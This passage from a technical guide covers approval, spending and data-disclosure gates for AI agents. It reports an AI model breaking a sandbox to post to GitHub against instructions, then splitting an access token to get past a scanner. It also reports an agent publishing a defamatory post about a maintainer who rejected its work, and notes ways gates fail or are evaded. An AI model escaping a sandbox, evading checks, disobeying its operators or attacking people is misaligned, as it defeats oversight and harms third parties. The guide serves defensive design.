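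The embargo rule works only if the call identifies the product, for example in a `product_id` field. If the agent leaves this field empty and describes the new lamp in the text, code can search for the lamp's name but will miss a hint such as "something bright is coming on Friday". A person or a model then has to interpret the text, as in Google's example of the unreleased earnings.

### Tying an approval to the exact text

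If the platform records a manager's approval only as "announcement 83: approved", the agent can then rewrite the announcement and the approval still appears to cover it. The platform can prevent this by attaching the approval to the content the manager approved.

It does so with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts that share one. Lambert's byte-for-byte approval tokens have the same purpose. The retailer's gate might look like this:

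```
fingerprint(post) = sha256(account, audience, text, images)

approve(post, manager):
    save fingerprint(post), manager, expiry = now + 24 hours

gate(post):
    if post.account is not on the list:              BLOCK
    if now < embargo_end(post.product_id):           BLOCK
    if post.text contains a known secret format:     BLOCK
    record = approvals.find(fingerprint(post))
    if record is missing, expired or already used:   HOLD
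    otherwise:                                       ALLOW
```

At ten o'clock, the agent drafts "The Arc lamp is back in stock, $60 until Sunday." The manager approves it, and the platform saves a fingerprint of the text, which begins `7c1e`. At two o'clock, the agent reads an email from an advertising seller claiming that lamps sell better at $50, changes the price, and calls `publish_post`. The gate computes the fingerprint of the new text, which begins `e09b`, and finds no approval for it. The platform holds the post and shows the manager both versions with the price highlighted. If she refuses the new version, the agent can still publish the $60 version until the approval expires.

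The catalogue price can also change after the manager approves the text. Suppose a colleague raises it to $65 at noon and the agent leaves the text alone. The fingerprint still matches, so the gate allows an announcement that is now wrong. The retailer can fix this by having the agent write `{price}` in place of a number. The platform fills in the catalogue price before the manager reads the text and again just before publication. After the change at noon, the second version says $65 and its fingerprint differs, so the gate holds the post for the manager.

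The fingerprint has to cover everything that readers will see. If the text includes a picture, the platform should hash the image file itself, because someone could replace the picture at the same web address. A linked page can also change after approval, and hashing the link won't detect that. Automatic changes such as GitHub's redactions and footers have to come before the approval, or the published text will differ from the approved one. Even swapping a straight apostrophe for a curly one voids the approval, but after such a false block the manager only has to glance at the text again.

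Only the saved record proves that a person approved the post, because any program can compute a matching fingerprint. The agent must therefore not be able to write to the place where the platform stores approvals. The same operation that publishes the post should also mark its approval as used, to avoid a repeat of the double refund.

### Truth, defamation and tone

Suppose the agent writes that the retailer's lamps last twice as long as a competitor's. Code can confirm that a manager approved this sentence, but not that it is true. If it is false and damages the competitor's reputation, it may be defamatory, but pattern matching can't check the facts and law that decide this. Tone also depends on circumstances, so a joke about power cuts that is normally harmless may be cruel the day after a storm.

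A hold sends these questions to someone who might know the answers. If the retailer publishes three announcements a day, a manager can read every one without much risk of the approval fatigue that sets in after dozens of requests. An agent that answers hundreds of public comments a day would need something else, such as a model judge that flags doubtful replies for a person to review.

According to *Threat Detection*, GitHub's system includes such a judge, a model that examines the agent's finished output before any of it takes effect. It answers yes or no to whether the output shows signs of manipulation by hidden instructions, a leaked secret or malicious code. One "yes" blocks everything from that run, and so does a failure of the judge. By default, the judge does not check truth or tone, though a developer can add questions to its prompt. It uses the same AI engine as the agent unless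 the developer chooses another, so the two may share blind spots.

An example on the same page shows how a mistake in ordinary code can override a judge's verdict. It adds Llama Guard, a classifier that labels text "safe" or "unsafe", and the code checks whether the classifier's answer contains the word "safe". "Unsafe" also contains "safe", so the check passes both labels. As with the $500 refund, one test call with a known answer would expose the error.

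For the retailer, reasonable severities would be:

| Failed check | Severity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account or channel not on the list | Block | One post is no reason for an exception |
| Embargo still in force | Block | The agent can try again later |
| Known secret format | Block | Copies of a leaked key may survive deletion |
| Required label missing | Block | The agent can add it at once |
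| More than 500 recipients | Hold | Some large mailings are legitimate |
| No valid approval for this exact text | Hold | A manager can supply one |
| Judge suspects a false claim or an attack on someone | Hold | The judge may be wrong |
| Judge dislikes the tone | Advisory warning | The harm is usually small |

### A model that posted to GitHub against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. The model found a significant improvement while OpenAI was evaluating it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which tell participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub.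 Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked this, so the model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then opened pull request 287 on the public repository.

OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other participants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. The request revealed a useful training method. Deleting the post would have been just as ineffective if it had revealed an unreleased product.

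The relevant check here is the one on channels. A list containing only the internal Slack channel would have settled the conflict between the two sets of instructions, because text in the benchmark's files can't add an entry to the list. But where the check is placed matters more than how it is worded. The model got around the sandbox, so it could also have bypassed a gate attached to a posting tool. Keeping every GitHub credential outside the sandbox would have been a stronger barrier, since opening a pull request requires an account. Even so, the model searched persistently for an hour and got past a barrier where earlier models had given up, so a company can't assume that a route is closed because no previous agent found it.

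OpenAI reports a second incident relevant to the rule about secret formats. The model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem, and a scanner blocked it after detecting an access token. The model then split the token in two and had its program join the pieces later, so the whole token never appeared in the text the scanner checked. A pattern check is good at catching a key that an agent pastes into a post by accident, but it offers little protection against an agent that is trying to get the key past it.

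OpenAI concludes that checking single actions is not enough for such models, and it now uses a monitor that reviews the whole course of the work and can pause it. Before publication, this would help catch information that no single post reveals, such as a launch date that five harmless posts might together give away. The ban on posting to GitHub does not need this kind of review, because a single call breaks it.

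### An agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and he closed the request because the project requires a person to be involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that emptied Summer Yue's inbox.

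The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that appears in the last part of Shambaugh's series, also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A file defining the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and the line "Don’t stand down."

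Most of the checks in the retailer's table would have let this post through. The blog was the agent's own authorised channel, there was no embargo, and the post, an angry essay of about 1,100 words, need not have contained a password. The approval check would have held it, because no one had approved the post. Code could also have applied a narrower rule, holding any post that names a person who recently rejected the agent's work. GitHub's records show who closed the request, so the gate could search the text for that person's name and username. That search would miss a phrase like "a certain gatekeeper at matplotlib", which a model judge might catch.

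Whether a hold would have helped depends on the person answering it. Someone who tells an agent not to ask might release every post unread or switch the gate off. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. These are one person's estimates, though he gives detailed evidence, including the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity. If the operator wanted the attack, a gate under the operator's control would not have stopped it.

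The operator also said the blog was meant to let them read what the agent was doing without receiving messages from it. A private log would have served just as well. For an agent that mainly reports to its owner, the simplest safeguard is to give it no public channel.

The damage continued after publication. The agent posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with invented quotations from Shambaugh. It later withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

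### Keeping the agent's output as a draft

A company can also build the system so that the agent cannot publish. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how Agentic Workflows does this. While the agent runs, it can read the repository but cannot change it. To open a pull request or post a comment, it can only add a request to a queue. After the agent has exited, code discards any type of change that the workflow doesn't permit, enforces limits on the number of changes, moderates the content and removes secrets. The model judge also runs before anything takes effect. A separate job with write permission then carries out the remaining requests.

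These checks run after the agent has stopped, so it can't respond to a refusal. This means it can't correct an honest mistake in the same run, but it also can't try another way past the check. OpenAI's model split its token only after the scanner had blocked its first attempt.

Pull requests from these workflows open as drafts unless the developer chooses otherwise, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* states that the agent cannot override this setting. A draft is a change that isn't ready to merge, but anyone can read it on a public repository. If OpenAI's model had opened its pull request as a draft, the other participants could still have copied the method. GitHub also warns that some workflows publish or merge changes automatically, depending on how the developer configures them. If a company wants a person to look first, it can put the job that writes behind GitHub's existing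 controls, which include required reviewers and waiting periods.

GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes how developers can preview an agent's changes. The agent does all its work, but the system skips every change and shows what the agent would have created, including titles and full texts. This makes staged mode safer than log-only mode. Developers can also stage one type of output, such as pull requests, and let comments go out normally.

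A block in this system can also be overridden. If the judge stops a run's output, someone with administrator or maintainer access to the repository can replay that run, and the system applies the stored changes as if the run had succeeded. The block is then closer to a hold, in the terms used for the retailer. Replaying a run is useful after a false alarm, provided the person reads the output first.

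WordPress.com, which hosts blogs and websites, began letting agents write and edit posts in March 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that the agent must describe each change and ask for confirmation before making it, and that new posts are drafts by default. Unlike a draft on a public GitHub repository, a WordPress draft is hidden from ordinary visitors. But Anthropic's *WordPress*, a page about connecting Claude to such sites, says users can choose whether the agent "asks before every change or goes ahead on its own", so they can turn the confirmation off.

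The value of the confirmation also depends on who records it. If the agent fills in the field stating that the user agreed, it could do so without ever having asked. The retailer can avoid relying on the agent's record by giving it a WordPress account with the Contributor role, which can write drafts but not publish them. A manager then publishes from her own account. If the agent tries to publish, WordPress blocks the attempt, even if the agent claims that she approved it.

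## The gate before spending

An agent can spend money by paying other people, as the retailer's agent does when it issues refunds and buys advertising. It also costs money to run, because model providers charge by the token and some tools charge for each use. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, an announcement from August 2026, describes a failure of each kind. One agent places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total. Another retries a failing tool through the night and uses up its token budget.

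The first agent spends money through a payment tool, where a gate can check every call. The second agent incurs charges even if it never makes a payment, so it needs a separate limit.

### Checks on a single payment

Before it looks at any total, the gate can check four things about a payment:

- Amount. CapFence's *Protect Payments With Thresholds*, from a small open-source project, allows transfers up to $1,000, requires approval above that and refuses anything over $50,000. The gate should count everything that leaves the account. Dakota, a payment platform, checks a payment of 100 with a fee of 10 as 110.
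- Payee. The gate should compare account numbers, because anyone can call themselves "Lamp Ads Ltd". For a refund, the number should come from the order record.
- Currency. If a customer in Japan paid ¥9,000 and the agent refunds 9,000 with the currency set to dollars, a gate that compares only the numbers will allow it.
- Duplicates. A payment request can time out after the money has moved. The agent then sees an error and tries again.

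To catch duplicates, the gate needs an identifier for the debt, such as "October invoice from seller 12". Cobo's *Batch transfers* recommends one stable identifier for each payout. If a second request has the same identifier, the platform returns the result of the first and does not pay again. The check fails if the program creates a new random identifier for each attempt, because a retry then looks like a new payment. Comparing the payee and amount is not enough, because a customer who returns two $60 lamps is owed two identical refunds.

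### Why small payments need a running total

Suppose the retailer limits each advertising purchase to $500, and the agent buys 40 placements at $490. Every purchase passes the check, and the retailer spends $19,600. With a limit of $100, the agent could spend the same sum in smaller purchases.

A rule that checks only the current request can't prevent overspending through repeated purchases, because the fortieth request may be identical to the first. The gate therefore has to check the total spent so far. Under a cap of $2,000 a day, four $490 purchases bring the total to $1,960. The gate refuses a fifth because it would bring the total to $2,450.

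The company also has to decide whether the cap covers all payees together or each one separately. Dakota warns that people often confuse the two. A shared cap of $10,000 a month limits the agent's total spending to that amount, however many payees there are. If each of three payees has its own $10,000 cap, the agent can spend $30,000 a month, and adding a fourth payee raises this to $40,000.

A spending limit can also easily count the wrong thing. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a daily limit in a cryptocurrency wallet. If a user exchanges $10 for a second currency and then exchanges that for a third, the wallet counts $20, even though the user still holds about $10. Going over the limit triggers a request for a second proof of identity, so the overcounting causes unnecessary holds but no refusals.

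### How Dogwood reads earlier events

Cedar evaluates each request by itself, so its policies can't enforce a cumulative cap. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can also depend on the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that existing Cedar policies still work and that Dogwood combines `permit` and `forbid` rules as before. Dogwood adds a condition that begins with `when temporal`.

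The system records up to three kinds of event for each tool call. A "request" event contains the arguments of an authorised call. If the tool succeeds, a "response" event follows with the result. An "error" event records that a policy denied the call or that the tool failed. A rule can check whether a certain event happened within a time window, count such events, or add up one of their fields. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the interpreter works out the answer from the history and passes it as an extra fact to Cedar, which makes the decision.

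AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a cumulative cap. In simplified form, it is:

```
forbid (principal, action == transfer_funds, resource)
when temporal
  { sum of "amount" in transfer_funds requests within 5m  >= 3000 };
```

The sum includes the request being checked. If an agent requests three transfers of 1,000 within five minutes, the total is 1,000 at the first check, 2,000 at the second and 3,000 at the third, so the gate refuses the third transfer. A company that wants to allow a total of exactly 3,000 has to write `>`, much as in the $500 refund example.

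Dogwood can also check for an approval. In AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a bank's agent may not refund more than $500 unless a supervisor approved the same charge in the last 30 minutes. The rule compares the charge number in the approval with the one in the refund, so an approval for one charge can't authorize a refund of another.

That rule reads the supervisor's answer from the approval tool's result. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, also from AWS, has a rule that instead checks for the word "approved" in the arguments of the approval call. If the agent could make that call, it could supply the word itself.

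### Three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap

A cap can fail when payments overlap. InfoQ recounts an example from AWS in which an agent requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. The gate checks all three before any of them has finished. One possible rule adds the current request to the payments that have already completed. Another adds up all requests, including the current one:

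| Transfer | Completed payments plus this one | All requests so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000, allowed | $2,000, allowed |
| Second | $2,000, allowed | $4,000, allowed |
| Third | $2,000, allowed | $6,000, refused |

Under the first rule, the agent spends $6,000. InfoQ points out that the two policies differ by a single word, with one summing `response` events and the other `request` events. The mistake is easy to miss in testing because both rules refuse the third transfer if a tester sends one at a time and waits for each to finish.

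AWS handles authorisation requests one at a time within each session, so the checks run in order. The first rule still fails, because the check on a transfer ends before the transfer does. Dwolla, a payment processor, is stricter and rejects concurrent transfers from the same funding source. That would be acceptable for the retailer's 300 refunds a day, though a busier company might find it slow.

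Summing requests is safer, but it also counts payments that fail. Suppose the first $2,000 transfer fails because the seller's account is closed, and the second succeeds. Only $2,000 has left the retailer's account, but the requests total $4,000. If the agent requests another $2,000, the gate blocks it, even though actual spending would reach only $4,000. This false block lasts until the failed request drops out of the time window.

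AWS's pages conflict on whether refused requests also count. According to the documentation, the system records a denied call as an error, not as a request. According to the post on writing policies in natural language, a denied refund still counts towards a limit on attempts. The difference matters if an agent that has spent $4,000 under the $5,000 cap is refused another $2,000 and then asks for $500. If the refused request doesn't count, the new total is $4,500 and the payment goes through. If it does count, the total is $6,500 and the gate blocks the payment. A company can find out which rule applies by sending these three requests to a test system.

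### Reserving money before paying

Reserving the money, which prevents the double refund for the lamp, can also avoid both the overspending and the false block under a cap. The platform needs a ledger, a record of every movement of money, that keeps what the agent has spent separate from what it has only reserved:

1. The gate adds the spent, reserved and requested amounts. If the sum is within the cap, it reserves the requested amount in the same database operation.
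2. The platform sends the payment.
3. If the payment succeeds, the ledger moves the amount from "reserved" to "spent".
4. If the payment fails, the ledger releases the reservation.

The first two of the three transfers reserve $4,000, and the gate blocks the third. When the first transfer fails, the ledger releases its $2,000. The agent can then request the third transfer again, and total spending ends at $4,000.

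If the bank doesn't reply to a payment request, the platform should keep the money reserved and use the payment's identifier to check with the bank whether the payment went through. Releasing the reservation without checking could let the agent spend the same money twice, while keeping such reservations indefinitely would gradually use up the cap.

AWS sells a service that lets agents make small payments for data and other online services. AWS's *Process a payment* shows that the service checks the budget before it signs a payment. If the signing fails, the payment doesn't count against the budget, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*.

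Kova's *Tipping bot*, an example for a cryptocurrency wallet, adds a payment to the recipient's daily total, then subtracts it if the total exceeds the cap. This stops concurrent payments from overspending, but it can briefly block a valid payment. If the cap is $100 and the total is $60, a $50 payment raises the total to $110 until the program subtracts it. A $30 payment should fit under the cap, but if it arrives before the subtraction, it raises the total to $140 and the program refuses it.

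Sometimes nobody knows the price in advance. The Paypers' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* reports that AWS's service supports an "upto" scheme, in which the agent agrees to a ceiling and pays for what it uses. A ledger should reserve the whole ceiling, then release what the agent doesn't spend. If it reserved only the expected price, several purchases that cost more than expected could together exceed the cap.

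### What a session's history leaves out

Dogwood's totals in AWS's system cover a single session, and each new session starts from zero. The calling program supplies the session's identifier, so AWS warns that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller".

The total can also reset without anyone trying to evade the cap. AWS recommends narrow sessions because each one handles only one authorisation request at a time, so the retailer might start a new session for every complaint. With a cap of $500 per session and 300 complaints a day, the agent could pay out $150,000 daily without exceeding the cap in any session. AWS says its system cannot enforce a daily limit across all of a customer's concurrent sessions.

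The pages are also inconsistent about requests without a session identifier. According to the documentation, these requests fail if the engine contains a temporal policy. According to the tutorial on temporal policies, the system generates an identifier, which would give each such request an empty history and make the cap useless. This behavior is also worth testing before relying on a cap.

The time window can be at most 24 hours, so a rule can't enforce a monthly advertising budget. The window is also rolling, so it doesn't reset at midnight. InfoQ reports that AWS plans to add windows tied to calendar times.

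Adding or updating a temporal policy also clears the history, because AWS ends the open sessions and new ones start empty. Suppose an agent has spent $1,900 by noon under a $2,000 cap, leaving it $100 to spend, and a manager lowers the cap to $1,500. In a new session, the agent can spend almost $1,500 more, for a total of about $3,400.

Companies that use temporal conditions also lose a way to find mistakes in their rules. Cedar comes with automated analysis, which uses logic to examine what a set of policies allows without trying every request. According to InfoQ, this analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Companies have to read and test the rules instead.

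AWS's tutorial shows why such tests are needed. It describes a rule that limits trades to $60,000 per session, but the printed code adds up a cost field from requests for market prices instead of from trades. The system might reject this code, because a price request may have no such field. If it accepted the code, trades would never increase the total. Testing one of the tutorial's own examples would expose the error, because the rule should refuse another $30,000 after $37,000 of trades, but the printed code would allow it.

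Session rules can stop an agent stuck in a loop and require one step to happen before another, but they don't limit how much the retailer loses in a month.

### Why a lasting cap belongs in the account

Advertising money leaves the same account whichever agent, session or employee spends it, so a limit on that account counts every payment, and restarting the agent doesn't reset it. Ripple's documentation describes wallets whose owners can limit a single transaction, the total in a moving time window and the total over the wallet's lifetime, and can combine these limits.

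If the retailer's bank doesn't offer the limit it wants, the retailer can enforce one in its own ledger. Every program that can pay from the account must use that ledger, or the ledger's spending total will be too low.

A bank usually can't tell a refund from an advertising purchase, so the retailer can keep its advertising money in a separate account. If an employee tops up the account to $20,000 on the first of each month and the bank allows no overdraft, the agent can't spend more than $20,000 in a month, even if every gate fails. The agent could still spend $20,000 on 31 October and another $20,000 on 1 November. Adding the $2,000 daily cap prevents this and gives people more time to notice a problem.

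AWS's payment service can limit how much an agent spends in each payment session. The example in AWS's *Create a payment session* sets this limit at $100. Once the agent reaches the limit, the service denies further payments. But the limit is optional, and each new session, which lasts between 15 minutes and eight hours, can have a new one. The retailer's own code should therefore create the sessions and track total spending across them, and the agent should not have permission to create more.

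### Limits on running costs

The model and tool bill grows through many cheap calls, most of which look normal. The gateway features AWS added in August include rate limits, which restrict how fast a caller can use resources. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) lists limits on requests per second or minute, tokens per minute, and new connections per second. A company can set different limits for different users, tools or models. Setting a rate to zero blocks that caller, which helps when an agent has gone wrong, though the change can take up to 30 seconds to take effect.

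Token use is hard to limit because nobody knows beforehand how long the model's answer will be. The gateway estimates the token count before the call and corrects it afterwards.

A rate limit slows spending but doesn't stop it. Suppose the retailer allows 100,000 tokens a minute and pays $5 per million tokens. An agent stuck in a loop for ten hours overnight could use 60 million tokens, which would cost $300. If the loop ran continuously for 30 days, the bill would be $21,600. The retailer could lower the limit, but a limit low enough to keep the monthly bill small might make the agent too slow on a busy afternoon.

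AWS's rate limits also fail open when a temporary error occurs. This is reasonable for model calls that cost a few cents each, because a short outage adds little to the bill.

To control total spending, a company can set a budget alert or a hard cap. An alert warns that spending has passed a set amount but doesn't stop the agent. If an agent costs $60 an hour and the alert arrives at one in the morning, the agent will have spent another $420 by the time an employee reads it at eight. A hard cap blocks further calls once the budget is spent. AWS's payment sessions work this way for data and tools that the agent buys, if someone has set a spending limit.

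A hard cap on model use needs the same kind of reservation as a payment. Before each call, the platform can reserve the cost of the longest answer it permits, then release whatever isn't spent. Without the reservation, ten agents could each start a call when there is only enough money left for one.

A hard cap can also stop an agent halfway through a task, for example after it has issued a refund but before it has written to the customer. The retailer could stop the agent from taking on new complaints at 90% of the budget and keep the last 10% for finishing the current ones. An alert at 70% would give an employee time to decide whether the agent is stuck or just handling a lot of complaints.

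### Payment limits that the buyer signs

The limits described so far depend on the company that runs the agent. Some new payment schemes also let the seller or payment network check what a buyer has authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this with digitally signed statements called mandates. *Agent Payments Protocol*, on the Universal Commerce Protocol blog, describes two of them, a Checkout Mandate that states what the user wants to buy and on what conditions, and a Payment Mandate that covers the amount, the means of payment and the timing.

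The user's device signs a mandate by combining the mandate's text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* notes that AP2 only produces proof of approval, and a card network or bank then makes the payment.

For example, a customer might sign a mandate that lets her own shopping agent buy a reading lamp for up to $80 before Friday. The agent chooses one of the retailer's lamps for $60 and presents the mandate. The retailer can verify the signature with her public key, then check that the product, price and date meet her conditions. If the agent had changed $80 to $800, the signature would no longer match. A bank or payment network that received the mandate could make the same checks before releasing the money.

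This is particularly useful when the customer isn't there to confirm the purchase. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops secure login standards, reports that version 0.2 of AP2 supports such "Human Not Present" payments based on instructions the user approved beforehand.

But a valid signature doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. If the agent presented the same $80 mandate to ten shops, each could find the signature genuine and the price acceptable, and the agent might spend $800. To prevent this, someone who sees all ten payments, such as the bank, has to record that the agent has used the mandate. A cumulative cap therefore needs a ledger even if it is signed. The signature also can't show that the customer understood what she was signing, or that the lamp is good for reading.

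AP2 is still at an early stage. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that on 28 April the alliance announced two groups to develop standards for these payments. The alliance also confirmed that Google had donated AP2 and that Mastercard had contributed a framework called Verifiable Intent. Lumar (2026) found large lists of partners and some early pilots by 28 July, but no verified use in production by a third party. If mandates become common, the retailer could accept them from customers' agents, but it can't yet rely on advertising sellers or banks to enforce signed limits on its own agent.

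### Severities for refunds and advertising

The same failed check can deserve a different response depending on what the payment is for. The retailer owes refunds to its customers, whereas it can usually buy an advertisement the next day. Reasonable severities would be:

| Failed check | Refunds | Advertising |
|---|---|---|
| More than the customer paid, or more than the seller's invoice | Block | Block |
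| Single payment above $500 | Hold | Hold |
| Payee not in the order record or on the list of sellers | Hold | Block |
| Wrong currency | Block | Block |
| Payment identifier already used | Block | Block |
| Daily total above the cap | Hold above $25,000 | Block above $2,000 |
| 80% of the monthly budget spent | Log entry | Advisory warning to the marketing manager |
| Ledger unavailable | Hold | Block |

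A refund to an unfamiliar account may be legitimate, because customers close bank accounts and lose cards. A manager can check with the customer. Payment to a new advertising seller can wait until an employee has added the seller to the list of approved sellers, which the agent must not be able to edit.

When the gate blocks a duplicate payment, its message to the agent should include the result of the first payment. Otherwise, the agent might conclude that the customer hasn't received her money and look for another way to pay her.

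The refund cap has to allow for normal variation. If the average refund is $60, the retailer's 300 daily refunds cost about $18,000. A shipment of 200 broken lamps would add $12,000, bringing the total to $30,000. Blocking refunds at $25,000 would leave about 83 customers without the money they are owed, so it is better to hold those refunds for approval. The platform could show the manager the total and its cause, then let her raise the cap once for that day so she doesn't have to approve 83 refunds separately.

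## The gate before personal data is used or disclosed

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", so the information doesn't have to be secret or embarrassing. A customer's name is personal data, and so is the entry for order 4471, because the retailer can look up who placed the order.

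The retailer's agent handles such data in five kinds of step, and each may need a gate:

- Reading a record. A lookup changes nothing in the database, but it puts the record into the model's input. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the customer's address at once. A lookup tool that returns only the price and the delivery date avoids this.
- Combining records. A list of streets and a list of purchases may each be harmless. Joined together, they might show that the only customer in one street bought a lamp for treating depression. A gate can refuse any result that covers fewer than, say, ten people.
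- Sending data outside. The agent can do this by email, in a public post, or by opening a web address that has the data in it.
- Storing data. If the agent saves a complaint in its memory file, the retailer has another copy to protect and eventually delete.
- Deleting data. A customer may ask the retailer to erase her record while the retailer still needs the invoice for its taxes.

Sending personal data is the hardest step to undo. The retailer can discard a bad combination of records and often restore a deleted one from a backup, but it can't take back what a recipient has read. The remaining harm depends on what leaked, since a bank can replace a card number within days but a customer can't change her date of birth or medical history.

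### Checks on facts that the system holds

A gate can often decide whether data may go somewhere without reading any text. Amazon gives the example of an agent that books medical appointments. A patient may read only her own record, and the gate enforces this by comparing two identifiers. In shortened form, the Cedar policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == getPatient, resource)
when   { login.role == "patient" &&
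         input.patient_id == login.patient_id };
```

The user in the test has logged in as `adult-patient-001`. When the agent requests that patient's record, the gate allows the call. If the agent requests the record of `pediatric-patient-001`, the identifiers differ, no `permit` matches and the gate refuses. The model supplies the identifier in the request, but the login system supplies the user's identifier, so nothing the user types can make the two match when the request is for another patient's record.

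This rule would also block a mother's request for her child's record. To allow it, the system needs a trusted record of each child's guardians.

Amazon's example also has a policy that permits access to the tools if the login includes `fhir:read`, a general right to read. Cedar needs only one matching `permit` to allow a request, so a patient whose login included `fhir:read` could read everyone's record, whether or not the identifiers matched. Writing the comparison as a `forbid` that applies unless the identifiers match would prevent this, because a `forbid` overrides every `permit`.

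A gate can also base its decision on what the agent has already read. Aguardic's *5 Policies Every AI Agent Should Follow Before Taking Action* (2026), from a company that sells such checks, describes an agent that admits patients. After the agent reads a patient's record, the platform labels the session as containing health information. The gate then lets the agent draft a summary for the patient's doctor but blocks it from emailing patient data to an outside company, because the session has the label and the recipient is external.

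The gate would make the same decision if the email contained only "See you on Tuesday." This makes the rule crude but hard to evade. The label would remain even if an agent spelled out a number in words or split it in two, as OpenAI's model did with its access token.

The rule is too crude for the retailer, because its agent reads an order in nearly every session and the gate would block nearly every reply. A better rule also checks the recipient: after reading a customer's order, the agent may email only the address on that order. This isn't enough if the agent has read two customers' orders in the same session, because it could send one customer's details to the other. The simplest solution is to give each customer a separate session.

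The platform also has to label every file that a labelled session writes, and every session that opens such a file. Otherwise, a new session could open the summary that the agent drafted for the doctor and, having no label, email it to anyone. Over time the labels spread to harmless documents, such as a sales total based on 2,000 orders, so an authorised person needs a way to remove labels.

The purpose of an email matters too. A customer who gave her address for a delivery hasn't necessarily agreed to receive advertising. The gate can look up her recorded consent, but it also needs the email's purpose as an input. The platform should set the purpose according to the job it has given the agent, because a model that fills it in can label an advertisement "order update".

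### Patterns, checksums and recognisers

The other way to protect personal data is to search the text for it. Whether a text contains personal data can depend on its meaning, so detectors look for signs of it instead.

A pattern detects an item by its form, so a pattern for email addresses always finds `anna@example.com` but never "anna at example dot com".

Some numbers also have a checksum, which is a digit chosen so that a calculation on the whole number comes out right. Payment cards use the Luhn check. Payment companies publish the card number 5555 5555 5555 4444 for testing, and the check on it works as follows:

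1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9. Each doubled 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and each doubled 4 becomes 8.
3. Add up all the digits. The number passes if the sum is a multiple of 10.

```
Original     5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   5 5 5 5   4 4 4 4
After step 2 1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   1 5 1 5   8 4 8 4
Sum          12      + 12      + 12      + 24      = 60
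```

The sum is 60, so the number passes. If someone mistyped the last digit as 5, the sum would be 61 and the number would fail. But one in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes, so a detector will flag some parcel numbers as card numbers. Flagging the test number would also be a false alarm, since it belongs to nobody.

US Social Security numbers have no checksum, so a detector has to rely on the nine-digit format and on clues such as the letters "SSN" nearby, and it reports a confidence score. In an AWS example, software translates the rule "Reject any dispute filing whose description contains a Social Security number" into code. The rule sets no confidence threshold, so the software uses the default and blocks at 0.2 or above. A threshold this low reduces misses but causes more false blocks. That may be the right trade-off for Social Security numbers, but the person who wrote the rule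 didn't choose it. The code also scans only the description, so it would miss a number in another field.

Names have no fixed form, so developers find them with a recogniser, a model trained on labelled examples to identify words that are likely to be names or places. A deterministic recogniser can still be wrong. If it classifies "Rose" as a flower in "Rose will collect the lamp", it will miss the customer's name every time it processes that sentence.

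Finding personal data also doesn't show whether the agent may send it. Almost every reply to a customer contains her own name, which she is entitled to see. Detectors are more useful on emails to outsiders, such as advertising sellers, because those emails should contain no customer data.

### When two-thirds of the alarms are false

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* recommends a detection service for agents that can read sensitive data. It lists added delay and over-blocking as risks, but not missed sensitive data, and it gives no rates. Published rates would be only a rough guide, because a detector that works well on medical notes may do badly on product complaints.

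Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when personal data is rare. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 10,000 emails to outsiders and 1% of them contain a customer's data. The detector has a recall of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of those emails, and it wrongly flags 2% of the others. These figures are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal data | 95 | 5 | 100 |
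| Contains none | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are right, about a third. If the gate blocks every flagged email, it stops 198 harmless ones to prevent 95 disclosures. That is better than having no check if a disclosure does more than about twice as much harm as a false block, which it usually will. Holding flagged emails for review would let a reviewer release the harmless ones, but two-thirds of what she reads would be false alarms, and she may start approving emails from habit. Neither blocking nor holding would stop the five disclosures that the gate doesn't flag.

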